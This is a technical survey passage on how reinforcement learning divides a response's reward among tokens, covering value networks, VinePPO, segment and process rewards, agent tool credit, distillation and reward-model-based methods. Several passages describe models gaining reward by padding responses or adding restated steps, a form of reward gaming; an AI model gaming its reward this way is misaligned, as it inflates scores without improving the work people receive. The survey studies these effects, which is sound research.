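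A reward model can also favour longer responses, and no averaging rule can fix this. Suppose it scores an answer at 2.0 and a padded version with the same content at 2.2. The exact gradient then favours padding, because the padded version gets a higher reward. The comparisons of averaging rules above mostly used maths answers that a program could check, so they rule out this cause but don't measure its effect in training on human judgements.

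One way to measure a reward model's length bias is to score pairs of answers that differ only in padding and ask annotators to compare the same pairs. If the annotators have no preference but the reward model prefers the longer answer, the error is in the reward model. An experiment could separate this error from the effect of the averaging rule during training by combining each rule with two versions of the reward model, one of them corrected for length. Growth in response length comes from the reward model if it disappears under the corrected reward, and from the division by length if it disappears when only the averaging rule changes.

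## Experiments that estimate each token's effect on the outcome

A shared advantage gives the right update on average, but it adds noise by crediting tokens that made no difference. Researchers have tried to remove this noise by estimating how much each token, step or tool call changed the chance of success. On short maths solutions, training with estimates made by re-running the model from intermediate points has clearly worked better than training with a shared advantage. The evidence is weaker for long responses and agents, because good estimates need more compute there and few experiments give the shared-advantage method the same amount of compute.

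### From one final score to token advantages

PPO's value network takes in a prefix and predicts the response's final reward. It is usually a copy of the language model with an output layer that gives one number instead of a probability for every token. Training minimises the squared error between its prediction at each prefix and the actual final reward. Most prefixes occur only once, with a single outcome, so the network has to generalise from similar prefixes.

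The change in the prediction across one token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that token, $\gamma$ is the discount factor (normally 1) and $\hat V$ is zero once the response is over. Suppose the network predicts a 0.5 chance of success before the first of five tokens, then 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 before the others, and the final reward is 0. The changes are 0, +0.4, 0, −0.7 and −0.2. They sum to −0.5, the final reward minus the first prediction, so the network has divided the response's shared advantage among its tokens.

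These changes are only as good as the predictions. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) lets developers choose how far to trust them, through a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
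| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the token. The second token gets −0.5 because the response later failed, even though the token made success more likely. Over many continuations it would still average +0.4, since 90% of them succeed. An inaccurate value network therefore adds only noise at $\lambda = 1$, but adds bias at lower values of $\lambda$.

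### Fresh continuations instead of a value network

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2024; ICML 2025) measured how accurate these predictions are. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step to estimate the true success rate. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that estimate. The value network's accuracy started low and slowly rose to 65%, and its errors were larger towards the end of a solution. For most of training, the network was close to chance at identifying the best of five next steps sampled from the same prefix.

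The same network scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in outcomes. Both results could be true if it had learned to predict which problems are easy but not which steps help. Updates within a response depend on predicting which steps help.

VinePPO removes the network. At each step boundary, it feeds the prefix back into the current model, samples $K$ continuations and averages their rewards:

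$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation. The difference between two neighbouring averages becomes the advantage of every token in the step between them. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on them.

With the default of nine continuations, 70–90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the true rate. Most of these were probably for prefixes whose outcome was nearly settled. If the true rate is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by 0.056. Sampling noise would also typically give an advantage of ±0.24 to a step that has no effect on a 50% chance of success. This is still less noisy than using a single outcome, which differs from 0.5 by 0.5.

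With two models, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Its lead was larger on MATH. Each training step took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | PPO, time per step | VinePPO, time per step | Steps to match PPO's best | Total time to match PPO's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
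| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

PPO and VinePPO differed in more than their value estimates, contrary to what Kazemnejad and colleagues say, so the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of credit assignment. Because the PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantage was one sampled outcome minus a prediction, while VinePPO's was the difference between two averages. The gain could come from better values, from averaging over more outcomes, or from both. Using VinePPO's values only as baselines, with $\lambda = 1$, would separate these explanations.

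The runs also capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Sampling nine continuations from each step boundary produces about as much text as 50 full responses when a solution has ten equal steps, and about as much as 450 when it has 100. Generating the continuations in parallel saves some time, but the method quickly becomes impractical for long reasoning.

### Estimating values at fewer points

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO), reduce the computation by estimating values only at the boundaries of multi-token segments. In SPO-chain, their version for short solutions, each segment contains five tokens whose probability was below a threshold. Only these tokens receive the segment's advantage, because a near-certain token can't change the expected outcome much.

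With the RhoMath model, SPO-chain scored 6–12 percentage points higher than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K. Segments with two low-probability tokens did slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 did much worse. So most of the benefit came from dividing the response into segments, and very fine divisions added little.

Guo and colleagues also tried GRPO with updates restricted to low-probability tokens, and SPO-chain without that restriction. The table gives the accuracy of all four combinations.

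| Source of the advantage | All tokens | Low-probability tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Shared across the response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Estimated for each segment (SPO-chain) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Estimating segment advantages added 9.3 points when every token received an update, but only 3.1 points when both methods skipped the likely tokens. Much of the gain was therefore possible without generating any continuations. Guo and colleagues suggest that skipping likely tokens improves credit assignment and may reduce overfitting. Reduced overfitting seems important here, because near-certain tokens have very small gradients and so should add little noise.

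For long reasoning, SPO-tree reuses its continuations as training data. It samples six openings, six continuations of each, and six endings for each of those, which gives 216 responses with many shared prefixes. A segment's advantage is its average outcome minus the average across its siblings, the segments that follow the same prefix. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, SPO-tree beat GRPO by 7–11 points on a test set of 500 MATH problems, with responses capped at about 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. The model normally writes long solutions, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the cap.

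### Repairing the value network

Value networks need no extra continuations, so they become more attractive as responses get longer. ByteDance's VC-PPO (2025) identified two reasons why they fail on long reasoning. First, developers often start the value network from a reward model, which was trained to score finished answers and so scores unfinished ones inaccurately. Second, a typical setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ multiplies the final reward's effect on an earlier token by 0.95 for every token in between, leaving 0.6% after 100 tokens and practically nothing after 1,000.

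VC-PPO first trains the value network on responses from a fixed policy. It then trains the network with $\lambda = 1$, so that the final reward reaches every prefix undiminished, and computes the policy's advantages with a lower $\lambda$. VAPO (2025), also from ByteDance, brings the policy's $\lambda$ closer to 1 for longer responses. With Qwen2.5-32B it scored 60% on AIME 2024, ten points above DAPO with the same base model. Without the initial training of the value network, it scored 11%.

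VAPO also included several changes unrelated to the value network, so the ten points don't measure the benefit of token-level credit. But the results show that value networks can work on long responses, and GLM-5.2's developers later went back to using one. VinePPO's accuracy test is therefore better evidence about a particular way of training value networks than about value networks in general.

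### Rewards for reasoning steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained process reward models on human labels for each reasoning step, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues scaled up the approach with the PRM800K dataset. Math-Shepherd replaced the human labels with labels based on sampled continuations. According to Zhang, it counts a step as correct if enough continuations from that step reach the right answer. These labels measure nearly the same thing as VinePPO, but Math-Shepherd trains a separate model to predict them, which saves sampling later and introduces prediction errors.

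PRIME (2025) trains its reward model on final outcomes, without step labels, while the policy is learning. It computes each token's reward from the log-ratio between that model and a reference model. This is the DPO formula, so even with a perfect fit, the log-ratios would be advantages under the best KL-penalised policy, which can differ from advantages under the current policy.

Adding up step scores also rewards a model for writing more steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 1.9, but adding ten harmless restatements at 0.9 each would raise it to 10.9. PURE (2025) instead values a prefix by the lowest score among the steps still to come, so padding can't make up for a bad step. Zhang reports that this reduces overoptimisation, though one mistaken low score would also cancel the credit for an otherwise good solution.

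### Agents that use tools

A shared advantage can cause particular problems for tool use. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analysed training runs in which failed episodes sometimes contained more tool tokens per turn than successful ones, making the total credit for tool use negative. Averaging over tokens made this worse. Retries did too, because a successful tool call after an error was still penalised if the episode failed. A negative total doesn't prove that the exact gradient discourages tools, since the average advantage at a prefix doesn't affect that gradient when samples are fresh. With few or old samples, though, negative credit can push the model away from calls that worked.

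*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes ProVer, which combines a language-model judge with fresh continuations. When some but fewer than half of the attempts at a task succeed, the judge compares a successful attempt with the failures and picks a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference. ProVer then restores the environment to its states before and after the segment and runs eight continuations from each. If the success rate is higher from the state after the segment, ProVer adds the difference in success rates to the advantage of every token in the segment.

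The experiments trained two Qwen3.5 models on three tasks, which were a simulated household, a simulated online shop and question answering with a search tool. The table gives average scores across the three tasks. CriticSearch uses a language model's verdicts on individual actions directly as credit. In the second row, GRPO samples as many extra responses as ProVer samples continuations.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
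|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra responses | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| CriticSearch | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

ProVer generated only 2–17% more tokens than GRPO with the larger model, and the judge cost 4–11 cents per training step. The judge's choice of segment seems to matter. When Jung and colleagues picked segments at random and kept everything else the same, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. On the search task, 63% of the segments the judge chose had a positive estimate, compared with 20% of random segments.

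Because ProVer discards negative estimates, it overestimates a segment's effect on average. If the success rate is 25% both before and after a segment, eight continuations from each point still give a positive difference about 38% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.09. The spread that Jung and colleagues report comes from testing each trained model three times, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

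Evidence-based credit assignment (ECA) avoids restarts by using the known correct answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, measure how likely the model finds that answer when it sees only the question $x$ and the documents $D$ retrieved so far:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log\pi(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell}),$$

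where $y^*$ is the correct answer and $L$ is its length in tokens. The model's own reasoning and queries are left out, so it can't earn credit by writing down a guess. In the better of two versions, a search's credit is the rise in $\Phi$ from just before that search to the end of the episode. If $\Phi$ goes from −8 to −4 after the first search, then falls to −7 and stays there, the first search is credited with a rise of 1. The method compares this rise with those in other attempts and adds a small bonus or penalty to the search's tokens. A search that finds no new documents can't earn a bonus.

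ECA provides a signal even when every attempt at a question fails, which happened for 40% of the groups in the run with the 3-billion-parameter model. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, whereas ECA gave nonzero credit in 98% of them. Average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 37.2% with GRPO to 38.2% with ECA for this model, and from 37.8% to 42.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The gain was larger with the 7-billion-parameter model partly because GRPO barely benefited from the increase in size. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from matching states, reached 41.1%.

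The choice of tokens to credit also mattered. When Wang and colleagues credited only the tokens of the search query, and not the reasoning before it, accuracy fell to 35.3%, below plain GRPO. They argue that the model decides what to search for while reasoning. Most of the query's tokens may therefore be nearly determined by the time the model writes them, so their true advantages would be close to zero. This variant also had a signal in 98% of the failed groups, so a signal at the wrong tokens can be worse than no signal. However, the gaps are only one or two points, and repeated training runs would make the ranking more convincing.

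ECA also changes what training rewards. $\Phi$ can end at a different level in each episode, so the bonus doesn't cancel as potential-based shaping would require. A model can get more reward for finding good documents even if it then answers incorrectly. The bonus is small, and rewarding good documents may be useful when no attempt succeeds. But a document that identifies an intermediate fact may get no credit, because it doesn't make the final answer more likely until a later search.

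In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model cites the turns it judges important when it summarises a long history to save space. The method compares cited actions across successful and failed attempts and strengthens the advantages of tokens in the cited turns. The paper reports better results than other agent-training methods on search and research tasks. The model may cite turns that fit a plausible story without affecting the outcome, though the comparison with failed attempts should filter out some of these.

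*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) disputes the premise that agents need more precisely placed credit. A program that checks the state of a database or file system can score only the steps that change that state, so it can't score reading or searching. The paper surveys common benchmarks, finds none where such a program could cover much more than 40% of steps, and concludes that developers in this setting have to spread credit evenly by default, unless their method has a learned judge or known step labels. ProVer can also score steps that only read information, because it compares the success rates of continuations instead of changes in state, but it requires an environment that developers can restore.

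### Another model's probabilities as a signal

On-policy distillation gets a separate signal for every token without estimating values. The student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. The token's reward is

$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t).$$

This is a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model. The student minimizes it by imitating the teacher, regardless of the outcome of the response. If student and teacher are equally likely to make a fatal mistake, the mistake gets a reward of zero, while a harmless difference in wording can get a large penalty.

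The method can still be very efficient when the teacher is good. The Qwen3 technical report (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with about 18,000. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and it can't show how to improve a model that has no better teacher.

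Self-distillation uses the same model as its own teacher, with extra information such as feedback or a solution. There is an ideal case where this gives exactly the right kind of credit. Let $V(s)$ be the model's chance of success from prefix $s$. If the extra information were simply that the response will succeed, Bayes' rule would give

$$\log\frac{\pi(v \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(v \mid s)} = \log V(s,v) - \log V(s).$$

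The log ratio of the two probabilities would then measure how much the token changed the chance of success. In the five-token example, it would be ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 for the second token and ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50 for the fourth. But a model that sees a hint doesn't apply Bayes' rule to its own future tokens, and it may favour words because they appear in the hint, whether or not they help.

*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) uses these gaps to adjust an outcome-based advantage. The teacher is the same model given a description of a relevant skill. The method sums the gaps within each turn and uses the sum as evidence to update a running estimate of the log-odds of success. Each turn's share of the advantage depends on how much it changes this estimate. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method reached 89.1% success in the simulated household, ahead of GRPO and other self-distillation methods.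 According to Li's ablations, the gain came from combining evidence over whole turns and taking earlier turns into account, not from the token gaps alone.

The adjustment can't change the sign of the advantage. A useful turn in a failed episode can therefore get a smaller penalty, but never a reward. This protects training from a misleading teacher, but it also gives up some of the benefit that accurate credit would bring.

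### What replay can identify

An estimate of a token's effect depends on what the token is compared with. Suppose a model writes token A 90% of the time and then succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise writes token B and succeeds with probability 0.3. Its average success rate is 0.75. The policy gradient uses A's advantage over this average, which is +0.05. To judge whether A was better than B, we would instead use the difference between their success rates, which is +0.5.

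According to Zhang, replay identifies such an effect if the experimenter restores the same state before each alternative, both alternatives are possible there, and the continuation policy and scoring rule are the same for both. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one alternative over the other under those conditions. This effect depends on the continuation policy, so a token's measured effect can change during training even if its text and prefix stay the same.

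Plain text generation nearly meets these conditions because the prefix is the whole state. However, feeding a prefix back into the model can give slightly different probabilities from resuming its saved internal state. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure this noise. Agents are harder to replay because a web page may have changed, and restoring a software environment can take seconds or minutes.

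Logs of past episodes can be much less informative. Zhang proves this with a case that we can restate for an agent with two tools. A hidden server setting is on half the time. The agent uses tool A whenever the setting is on and tool B whenever it is off, and always succeeds. The log records only the tool and the success. In one possible world, A always works and B works only when the setting is off, so A is better by 0.5 on average. In another, B always works and A works only when the setting is on, so B is better by 0.5 on average. Both worlds produce the same log, so no analysis of the log can determine which tool is better.

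This doesn't undermine the policy gradient, because the example requires the agent's choice to depend on something missing from the log, such as a screenshot or a human operator's advice. If a language model samples its action from the complete recorded prefix, the choice is independent of anything hidden, given that prefix, and enough samples from it would show which tool works better on average. The problem returns when a method compares actions across different prefixes, or when a judge reads one transcript and guesses what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang therefore treats scores from judges, reward models and value networks as proxies unless researchers check them against restored runs. The same caution applies to ECA's answer probabilities and to the gaps in self-distillation.

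### Better credit or more responses

Most studies don't establish whether a fixed amount of compute improves a model more when it is used for precise credit or for more responses with a shared advantage. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers and audits 42 of them in detail, though these 42 are not a random sample. Of the audited papers, 39 tested their credit mechanism with an ablation, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget of the methods they compared. Only ten repeated the training to measure uncertainty, including one of the 15 papers on reasoning.

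VinePPO's timing results and ProVer's comparison with extra GRPO responses are therefore unusually informative, since both account for the compute used by the continuations. Both favour better credit assignment, but they cover only short maths solutions and fairly small agent tasks. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as responses get longer, because a shared advantage becomes less informative. Longer responses also make continuations take more compute, so testing which effect is larger would require varying response length at a fixed compute budget.

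## Experiments that divide a human judgement among tokens

When a person prefers one answer to another, their choice doesn't show which words led to it. Researchers have tried to infer those words from reward models and preference data, and some have asked people to mark them. Several of these methods beat training with one score per response, and in a few controlled comparisons the gain depended on which tokens got the credit. But most of the evidence comes from language-model judges, and one of the best-known methods did worse than plain GRPO when another group reran it.

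### The reward model's score after each token

In 2024, Chan and colleagues divided a response's score among its tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the model's internal calculations. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead credit each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

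Suppose the prompt alone scores 0.1, adding "Yes" raises the score to 0.6, and the finished answer scores 0.8. "Yes" then receives a credit of 0.5, and the other tokens' credits sum to 0.2. A reward model already computes an internal state at every position, so these scores need almost no extra compute.

The token rewards add up to the response's score minus the prompt's score. RED is therefore a form of potential-based shaping, and with full returns the prefix's score acts as a baseline. An accurate value network would provide a better baseline, so RED should help most when the value network is inaccurate.

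The experiments used three base models and three datasets: Nectar for question answering, TL;DR for summarising Reddit posts, and SafeRLHF for balancing helpfulness against harm. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the version before reinforcement learning. For Nectar and TL;DR, the table gives the reward model's average score and the trained model's win rate minus its loss rate in GPT-4's comparisons, in percentage points.

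| Task and base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2 | +39 |
| Nectar, Llama-3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.222 | +15 | +33 |
| TL;DR, Llama-3-8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | +59.5 | +57 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | +31 | +44 |

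RED raised the reward score in all six of these settings, but GPT-4's margin clearly improved in only three. Attention-based credit got lower reward scores than PPO in all four of the settings that tested both, though GPT-4 slightly preferred the LLaMA-7B summaries trained with attention-based credit.

Li and colleagues also report gains from combining RED with leave-one-out REINFORCE. This is puzzling because that method, in its usual form, uses only each response's total reward. RED lowers the total by the same amount for every response to a prompt, and the leave-one-out baseline cancels this change exactly. The gains probably come from a different implementation or from variation between runs.

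Another test added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total fixed. RED still beat PPO when the noise was as large as the spread of the rewards. This shows that RED tolerates random errors, but a reward model's errors may be systematic, for example if it consistently overrates confident openings.

### Scores for unfinished responses

RED relies on a reward model's scores for text that stops mid-sentence. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on finished responses may give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones, because the training loss never includes them. *TreeBoN* (2024) tracked one such model's scores sentence by sentence on 100 prompts and called the partial scores "chaotic and not accurate". A response that scored low partway through could still finish with a very high score.

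In other measurements, the scores of partial responses appear to track final scores more closely. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and its final score, but some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured the correlation on 50 prompts and found that it rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third.

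These correlations don't show that the scores can credit individual tokens. Even at a correlation of 0.97, the typical prediction error is about a quarter of the spread in final scores, and one token's real effect is usually much smaller than this error. PPO's value networks had the same problem on maths. They predicted outcomes well overall but were poor at ranking the possible next steps.

Another problem is that a reward model may score a prefix as if it were the whole answer, whereas credit assignment requires the expected final score if the policy continues from that prefix. For example, "There are two exceptions" would be a bad complete answer, but it may lead to very good ones.

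One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes too. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* applies the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes of every length. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains the model to score partial and full responses consistently, and gives short prefixes less weight because they are harder to judge. A good opening can still get a losing label because of what came after it, but with enough comparisons, a prefix's score should reflect how often responses that start that way win.

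### Scores for short stretches of text

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model to score segments, which are usually phrases. A new segment starts wherever the next token is hard to predict, measured by the entropy of the model's probabilities. The score of a response with $K$ segments is the average of its segment scores:

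$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(s_k, a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is a segment and $s_k$ is the text before it. The model learns from ordinary comparisons of whole responses, with $e$ in place of the usual score. During PPO, each segment's reward is split evenly among its tokens.

The table compares three ways of dividing the reward, each with its own reward model. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Models from the GPT-4 family judged the responses on both benchmarks.

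| Base model | Whole response | Each token | Each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 27.1%, 31.3% | 27.8%, 27.2% | 31.1%, 34.0% |
| Phi-3.1-mini (3.8B) | 19.4%, 19.5% | 22.5%, 23.2% | 26.2%, 28.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2%, 18.7% | 23.8%, 26.0% | 25.1%, 30.4% |

Two further runs on Phi-3-mini each combined one method's reward model with the other method's way of scoring. In one, the segment-trained reward model gave only one score per response. The results were 27.2% and 30.9%, about the same as with an ordinary reward model, so a better reward model doesn't explain the gain. In the other, an ordinary reward model scored the segments. The results fell to 14.4% and 11.1%, and the average AlpacaEval response shrank from 2,164 characters to 691. This is direct evidence that a reward model trained on finished responses can score unfinished ones poorly.

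However, segment rewards changed the total reward as well as its placement. The reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, but PPO maximises their sum. If two segments score 1 each, adding a third that scores 0.5 lowers the average to 0.83 but raises the sum from 2 to 2.5. Segment rewards could therefore favour different responses from those favoured by the single score.

To limit such effects, Yin and colleagues normalise each segment's score by the mean and spread typical of its position in the response. Without any normalisation, the method scored 19.6% on AlpacaEval, well below ordinary PPO. Normalisation therefore made a bigger difference than the four-point gain over whole-response rewards, so the method's success depends on it as well as on dividing the reward finely.

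### Token rewards from a DPO model

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method in *DPO Meets PPO*, trains a model with DPO and uses its log-ratios as token rewards. As shown earlier, such log-ratios are valid advantages for some reward, but comparisons can't confirm that they credit the right words. Each token earns

$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta_3 R(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[y_t = \text{end}].$$

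The middle term is the usual KL penalty, and the last term is an ordinary reward model's score for the whole response. PPO trains on the sum. The experiments used Llama-3-8B and included variants that placed the reward at different positions in the response. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and style-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Source of the total reward | Where the DPO reward goes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
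|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model | Not used | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| DDPO | DPO model and reward model | Last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| Semi-RTO | DPO model and reward model | End of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO | DPO model and reward model | Every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RS-PPO | Reward model | Every token, cancelled at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

DDPO, Semi-RTO and RTO assign the same total reward to any given response, so differences in their results come from how they distribute it among the tokens. Spreading the reward over the tokens instead of putting it all at the end added about six points on AlpacaEval 2 and seven on Arena-Hard. RS-PPO subtracts the DPO model's total at the last token, so the total reward is just the reward model's score, and it did about as well as RTO. The DPO model therefore seems to help by shaping the reward across tokens, with its score for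 the whole response adding little.

The comparison between PPO and RS-PPO is less controlled, because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO a 1-billion-parameter one. The benefit of spreading the reward may also depend on the value network. *DPO Meets PPO* mentions using a much smaller value network to save compute, and a weak one is particularly poor at carrying a final reward back to early tokens. Repeating the comparison with a well-trained value network would show how much of the gain remains.

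*DPO Meets PPO* describes its training data, UltraFeedback, as human feedback, but a language model produced the ratings. Language models also judge the answers on both benchmarks, so RTO may partly be learning preferences that these models share. This matters less for the comparison between RTO and DDPO, which learn from the same ratings, but the results don't show whether people would prefer RTO's answers.

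The paper also makes a theoretical case for token rewards. Suppose there are $A$ possible tokens at each step, responses have $H$ tokens, and a response's reward is its log-probability under an ideal model. A learner that receives only each response's total reward may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. If the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, a learner that also receives each token's log-probability needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ tries.

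If there are ten possible tokens, responses are 20 tokens long, and the best response has probability at least 1 in 1,000, the numbers are $10^{20}$ and $10^4$. The second is much smaller because adding tokens to a prefix cannot raise its probability, so once a prefix falls below 1 in 1,000, the learner can skip every response that starts with it.

This is a valid example of how token rewards can help, but it is weak evidence that they help in RTO. The learner in the proof searches blindly, while a pretrained model already writes good responses fairly often. If it writes the best response once in 1,000 attempts, a few thousand samples, each scored only as a whole, should be enough to find it. The proof also assumes exact token rewards, but a DPO model only estimates them.

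### Reward-model gradients

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, a paper from October 2026, avoid scoring prefixes altogether. Their method, DATC, runs the reward model on the finished response and asks how the score would change if each token were slightly different. A reward model represents every token $v$ as a vector $W_v$, so the gradient $f_t$ of the score with respect to the vector at position $t$ gives a linear estimate for every possible replacement:

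$$C_t(v) = f_t \cdot \Big(W_v - \sum_u \pi(u \mid s_t)\,W_u\Big).$$

This estimates how much better $v$ would be than the policy's average choice at that position. The next formula estimates the effect of making the sampled token more likely, given that this also makes the alternatives less likely:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_v \pi(v \mid s_t)^2\,C_t(v)\Big],$$

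where $\sigma$ is GRPO's divisor for the group. DATC then multiplies the shared advantage $A$ by a weight for each token:

$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}}.$$

The weights average 1, and in the main experiments the temperature $\tau$ keeps them between 0.25 and 4. Tokens that seem to raise the score get most of the reinforcement when a response's advantage is positive, and tokens that seem to lower it get most of the penalty when the advantage is negative. For example, one low-scoring response listed rainforest rain under the heading "Tap water", and "water" got a high weight.

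The policies learned from UltraFeedback prompts, with responses scored by reward models from the Skywork family. GPT-4.1 judged AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
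| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

DATC's gains were largest with Qwen3-14B-Base. With the instruction-tuned Qwen model, its gains were smaller than the variation between its training runs. By the end of training, DATC's responses were shorter than GRPO's for both base models, so a judge's preference for longer responses can't explain the gains with those models. DATC took 6–9% more GPU time than GRPO.

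In the most informative test, Hu and colleagues shuffled DATC's weights among the tokens of each response. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO's, so the gain depended on which tokens got the larger weights. P2T, an earlier method that also uses reward-model gradients but not the policy's probabilities, did about as well as GRPO. RED did much worse than GRPO, scoring 13.2% on AlpacaEval. Hu and colleagues may have tuned RED poorly, since it competes with their own method, but its gains also may not carry over to their base model, which is newer and larger than those in RED's own experiments.

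Hu and colleagues also had seven people choose the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 prompts. The response with the most votes won, and DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and RED 4. This agrees with the language-model judges, but a response could win with only three of the seven votes, so the totals may exaggerate a modest preference.

DATC keeps all the later tokens fixed, so it estimates something different from a token's advantage. Suppose an answer opens with "Yes" and then defends that view. Replacing "Yes" with "No" would make the answer contradict itself, so the gradient would favour "Yes" even if the policy could have produced a better answer starting with "No". DATC also never reverses the sign of the advantage, and a mistake in a good response still gets at least a quarter of the normal reinforcement.

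### Words that people mark

People can also say directly which parts of a response are good or bad. In 2023, Wu and colleagues used human labels on short stretches of text to train separate reward models for different goals. They then ran PPO with a weighted sum of the models' scores. The approach didn't become standard, largely because such labels take a lot of work.

More recent evidence suggests that marking text can add little to the time annotators spend comparing responses. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two responses, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, to compare and mark them. The prompts were deliberately difficult and the responses long, so reading probably took most of the time.

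The annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones in 277 responses. They agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on exact passages, partly because nobody had to mark every flaw. Training therefore shouldn't treat unmarked text as good.

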